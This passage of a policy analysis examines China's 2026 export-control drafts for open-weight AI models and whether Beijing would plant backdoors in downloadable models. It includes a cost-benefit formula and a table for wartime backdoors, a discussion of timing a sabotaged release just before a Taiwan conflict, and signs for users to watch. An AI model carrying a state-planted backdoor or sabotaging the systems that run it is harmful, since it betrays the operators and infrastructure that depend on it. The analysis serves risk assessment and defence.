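Chinese scholars have proposed "tiered governance", under which the government would control advanced models more tightly than basic ones. Cheung and Wang describe a version that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's plan, developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork before publishing it. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or be open only within strict limits.

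Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second criterion could eventually cover most good coding models. A senior engineer at Zhipu was less worried, telling Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. The United States does, but it already has better models.

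In July 2026, ten days before Xi praised openness in Shanghai, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had spent the past month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The limits could apply to both open-weight and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Officials also suggested punishing leaks or theft of AI technology under national security law. Tan (2026) argues in *China wants the world to use its AI* that Beijing is trying to keep its most valuable technology under control while making Chinese technology indispensable abroad.

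Beijing could close models for security reasons even if it still valued foreign goodwill. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, as saying that China may find the most capable open models "too dangerous to be released" as their cyber and biological risks grow. Webster also thinks cyber threats to China could lead to a clampdown. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to one, because officials already watch the domestic internet closely.

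### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), labs would need a licence to export the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

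No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the second. More will soon exceed it, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third criterion is the vaguest, because a model could qualify through performance, heavy use or efficient training, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

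The draft resembles Chen's tiers but is lenient towards open release. The Commerce Ministry said in published answers that labs would get automatic licences for open-sourcing, with approval almost as soon as they filed. Technology already in the public domain would need no licence, and WAICO members would get extra help with some exports. Beijing would therefore gain the power to stop open releases but would not use it yet. Thorbecke reads the proposal the same way in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*.

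These concessions are not yet law. The public consultation ended in mid-November, and no final version had been reported by early December. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, warns companies not to treat the promised automatic licences as exemptions they already have. But a temporary rule took effect at once and requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

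Registration doesn't seem to have stopped open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed it within a week, according to a state-affiliated social media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), though that account had reason to make the process look easy. Moonshot's release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence. In late November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open model, so Beijing was still promoting the kind of release it had just proposed to license.

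Beijing's restraint could weaken if its stake in open-source leadership shrinks. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest flagship model may be a sign of this, though the company may just have wanted more revenue from its hosted service.

China is also drafting standards for the release and reuse of open models. In early November the planning ministry said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines, according to Ding and Anderson. Two labs, Tencent and Moonshot, have already reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release.

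The effect on sabotage would depend on what the standards require. Mandatory training records would make a planted backdoor easier to trace, and Beijing would find it harder to blame a rogue employee for a backdoor in a model its inspectors had approved. But if labs had to give a state body their unreleased weights, more officials would have a chance to tamper with them.

### Would partial closure reduce the stake?

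Closing only the largest models would probably leave most of Beijing's stake in place, because small models account for most downloads and few of them would meet the draft's criteria. Foreigners could also keep using the closed flagship models through Chinese companies' hosted services, which the draft exempts. Those services would also lose customers if someone found a state backdoor in one of the same company's open models.

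The largest models matter more to Beijing's reputation than one would expect from their download numbers. If China offered them only to paying customers, its offer to developing countries would look more like America's.

Suppose closure cut the stake from 100 to 70. With a ten-year horizon and certain attribution, the threshold would fall from 65 to 46 if the yearly risk of discovery were 10 percent, and from 18 to 13 if it were 2 percent. At the 10 percent risk, a backdoor worth 30 would still not be justified unless the stake itself fell below about 46.

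Closing the best Chinese models would also reduce what Chinese intelligence could gain from backdoors. A bank could no longer run the best Chinese model on its own servers, and a backdoor in a smaller model would probably give access to less important work. If the bank used the hosted version, Chinese intelligence might not need a backdoor.

Beijing can't add a backdoor to weights that people have already downloaded, so a smaller stake in open-source leadership would weaken the restraint only for future releases, unless officials expected the change. An official who knew in 2026 that China would stop publishing its best models in 2028 would already expect a later scandal to do less damage.

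American policy could reduce Beijing's stake even if Beijing changes nothing. In November 2026, Washington extended its chip controls to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models could fall nine months behind American ones, compared with three to six months in September. Foreigners might then lose interest in Chinese models, although many would stay for the lower price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to a congressional report described in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026).

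### What would a war over Taiwan change?

Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. If the United States joined a war over the island, disrupting an American port or military supplier could be worth far more to China than stealing a company's files. Beijing would also have little goodwill left to lose in Washington or Tokyo.

In a war, China would still want the goodwill of developing countries. Many of them refused to join sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China would want them to stay out of sanctions against it too. Even if a backdoor triggered only in American systems, a ministry in Kenya running the same weights would learn that China had planted it. Beijing might sacrifice that goodwill if it feared losing the war.

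Chinese intelligence would need to plant a backdoor in a downloadable model before a war, because nobody in Beijing could alter a clean copy that an American port operator had already downloaded. According to Uren, the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed, though not that the original was clean. A hosted service offers no such protection, because its provider could change the model on the first day of a war.

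A state that wanted a wartime backdoor would therefore have to risk a scandal in peacetime, when it still had the most to lose. Let *t* be the number of years between release and the possible war, *q* the chance that the war happens then, and *W* the value of a working backdoor if it does. For a state that feels the whole loss, planting the backdoor is worthwhile only if

*q × (1 − h)^t × W > a × [1 − (1 − h)^t] × S*

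The left side is the expected gain. Beijing gains only if the war happens and nobody has found the backdoor first. The right side is the expected loss from discovery before then. The table shows how large *W* must be for a possible war three years after release, if the stake is 100 and attribution is certain.

| Chance of war | *W* needed with a 10% yearly risk of discovery | *W* needed with a 2% yearly risk |
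|---|---|---|
| 10% | 372 | 62 |
| 50% | 74 | 12 |
| 100% | 37 | 6 |

A backdoor would have to be worth almost four times Beijing's entire stake to justify the risk if war is unlikely and testers are good at finding backdoors, but almost any useful backdoor would justify it if war is certain and detection is poor. The formula leaves out the chance that the target replaces the model, as well as any loss after the war begins or if the war never happens. Including these would make planting a backdoor less attractive.

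Nobody outside China's leadership knows what value its leaders would give *q*. In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi had told the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. The order is good evidence that China is preparing for war, but weaker evidence that its leaders expect one.

Chinese hackers have risked discovery for years to keep access to American infrastructure. That shows a willingness to prepare early, but Alibaba's customers had no reason to delete Qwen when those intrusions were discovered.

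### Could Beijing wait until a war was close?

China could publish clean models for years and put a backdoor in the last release before a war, which is a serious weakness in the timing argument. With a 50 percent chance of war and a 10 percent yearly risk of discovery, a backdoor planted three years ahead would have to be worth 74 percent of what Beijing would lose if it were discovered, but one planted six months ahead would have to be worth only about 11 percent. Chinese intelligence could also develop the method in private beforehand, leaving outsiders no weights to examine.

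Beijing would be best placed to do this if it chose the date of the war. It would have much less warning if the fighting grew out of a collision between ships or a sudden political crisis in Taiwan.

Even if Beijing had a date in mind, it would need a suitable release at the right time. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November launch, and new American chip controls could delay it until 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Labs could use a minor update instead, but fewer important customers might install it.

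The targets would then have to adopt the model in time. Start-ups that use routing services can switch models in a day, but a port operator or defence supplier may spend months testing a new one. If the backdoor worked by putting flaws in software, the targets would also have to use the model to write code and then ship that code. Signs of a coming war would give foreign governments a reason to ban Chinese models or stop companies from updating them.

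A backdoored model released once a crisis has begun would work best against customers who update quickly. It would be less useful against slow, careful organisations, where a backdoor would give an attacker the most beyond what ordinary hacking can achieve. Beijing's restraint before a crisis protects the copies people already have, but it is weak evidence that models released during the crisis are safe. An organisation that kept a well-tested older model would avoid the risk of a last-minute backdoor but would miss security fixes.

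### Closed markets

Beijing has less to lose in countries that already reject Chinese models. If the United States accounted for 30 of the 100 points at stake and shut the models out completely, the threshold would fall from 65 to 46, but Chinese intelligence would also lose many of its American targets. In practice, the American market is only partly closed. Federal agencies have banned DeepSeek, yet in August 2026 about 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. Chinese intelligence could therefore still target private companies in a country where Beijing has little official goodwill left to lose. But Beijing is still trying to win over the governments of developing countries, and a backdoor aimed only at Americans would put that effort at risk because everyone downloads the same weights.

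### Signs to watch

The final export rules will be the clearest early sign of how much Beijing still values open release. If Beijing keeps automatic licences and approves large models within days, its stake has probably not shrunk. Long delays or refusals for ordinary general-purpose models would suggest that it is shrinking. A ban on models built for hacking would be much weaker evidence, because the United States has also restricted such models.

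The restraint could also weaken if Zhipu and Moonshot kept the weights of their next flagships private, as Alibaba has with its best models. Their reasons might be commercial rather than political, but Beijing would have less to lose either way. It would be more worrying if officials also began offering WAICO members hosted access instead of downloadable models.

The restraint would be stronger if Chinese standards let independent foreign auditors inspect training records, or if researchers showed they could find context-dependent triggers in the largest models. Either would make sabotage more likely to be discovered. Filing rules that only Chinese officials can check would help much less.

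A change in which models the Chinese state uses could be especially revealing. If ministries and military units switched from the published weights to separately trained versions, Beijing would have one less reason to keep the published weights clean. The switch might have an innocent reason, such as training a model on classified documents. It would be more suspicious if officials also warned domestic users against the public release.

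During a crisis over Taiwan, the timing of releases would matter more than Beijing's statements about openness. An unscheduled release, free hosting abroad and pressure on foreign customers to upgrade quickly would all be reasons to delay installing the new model.
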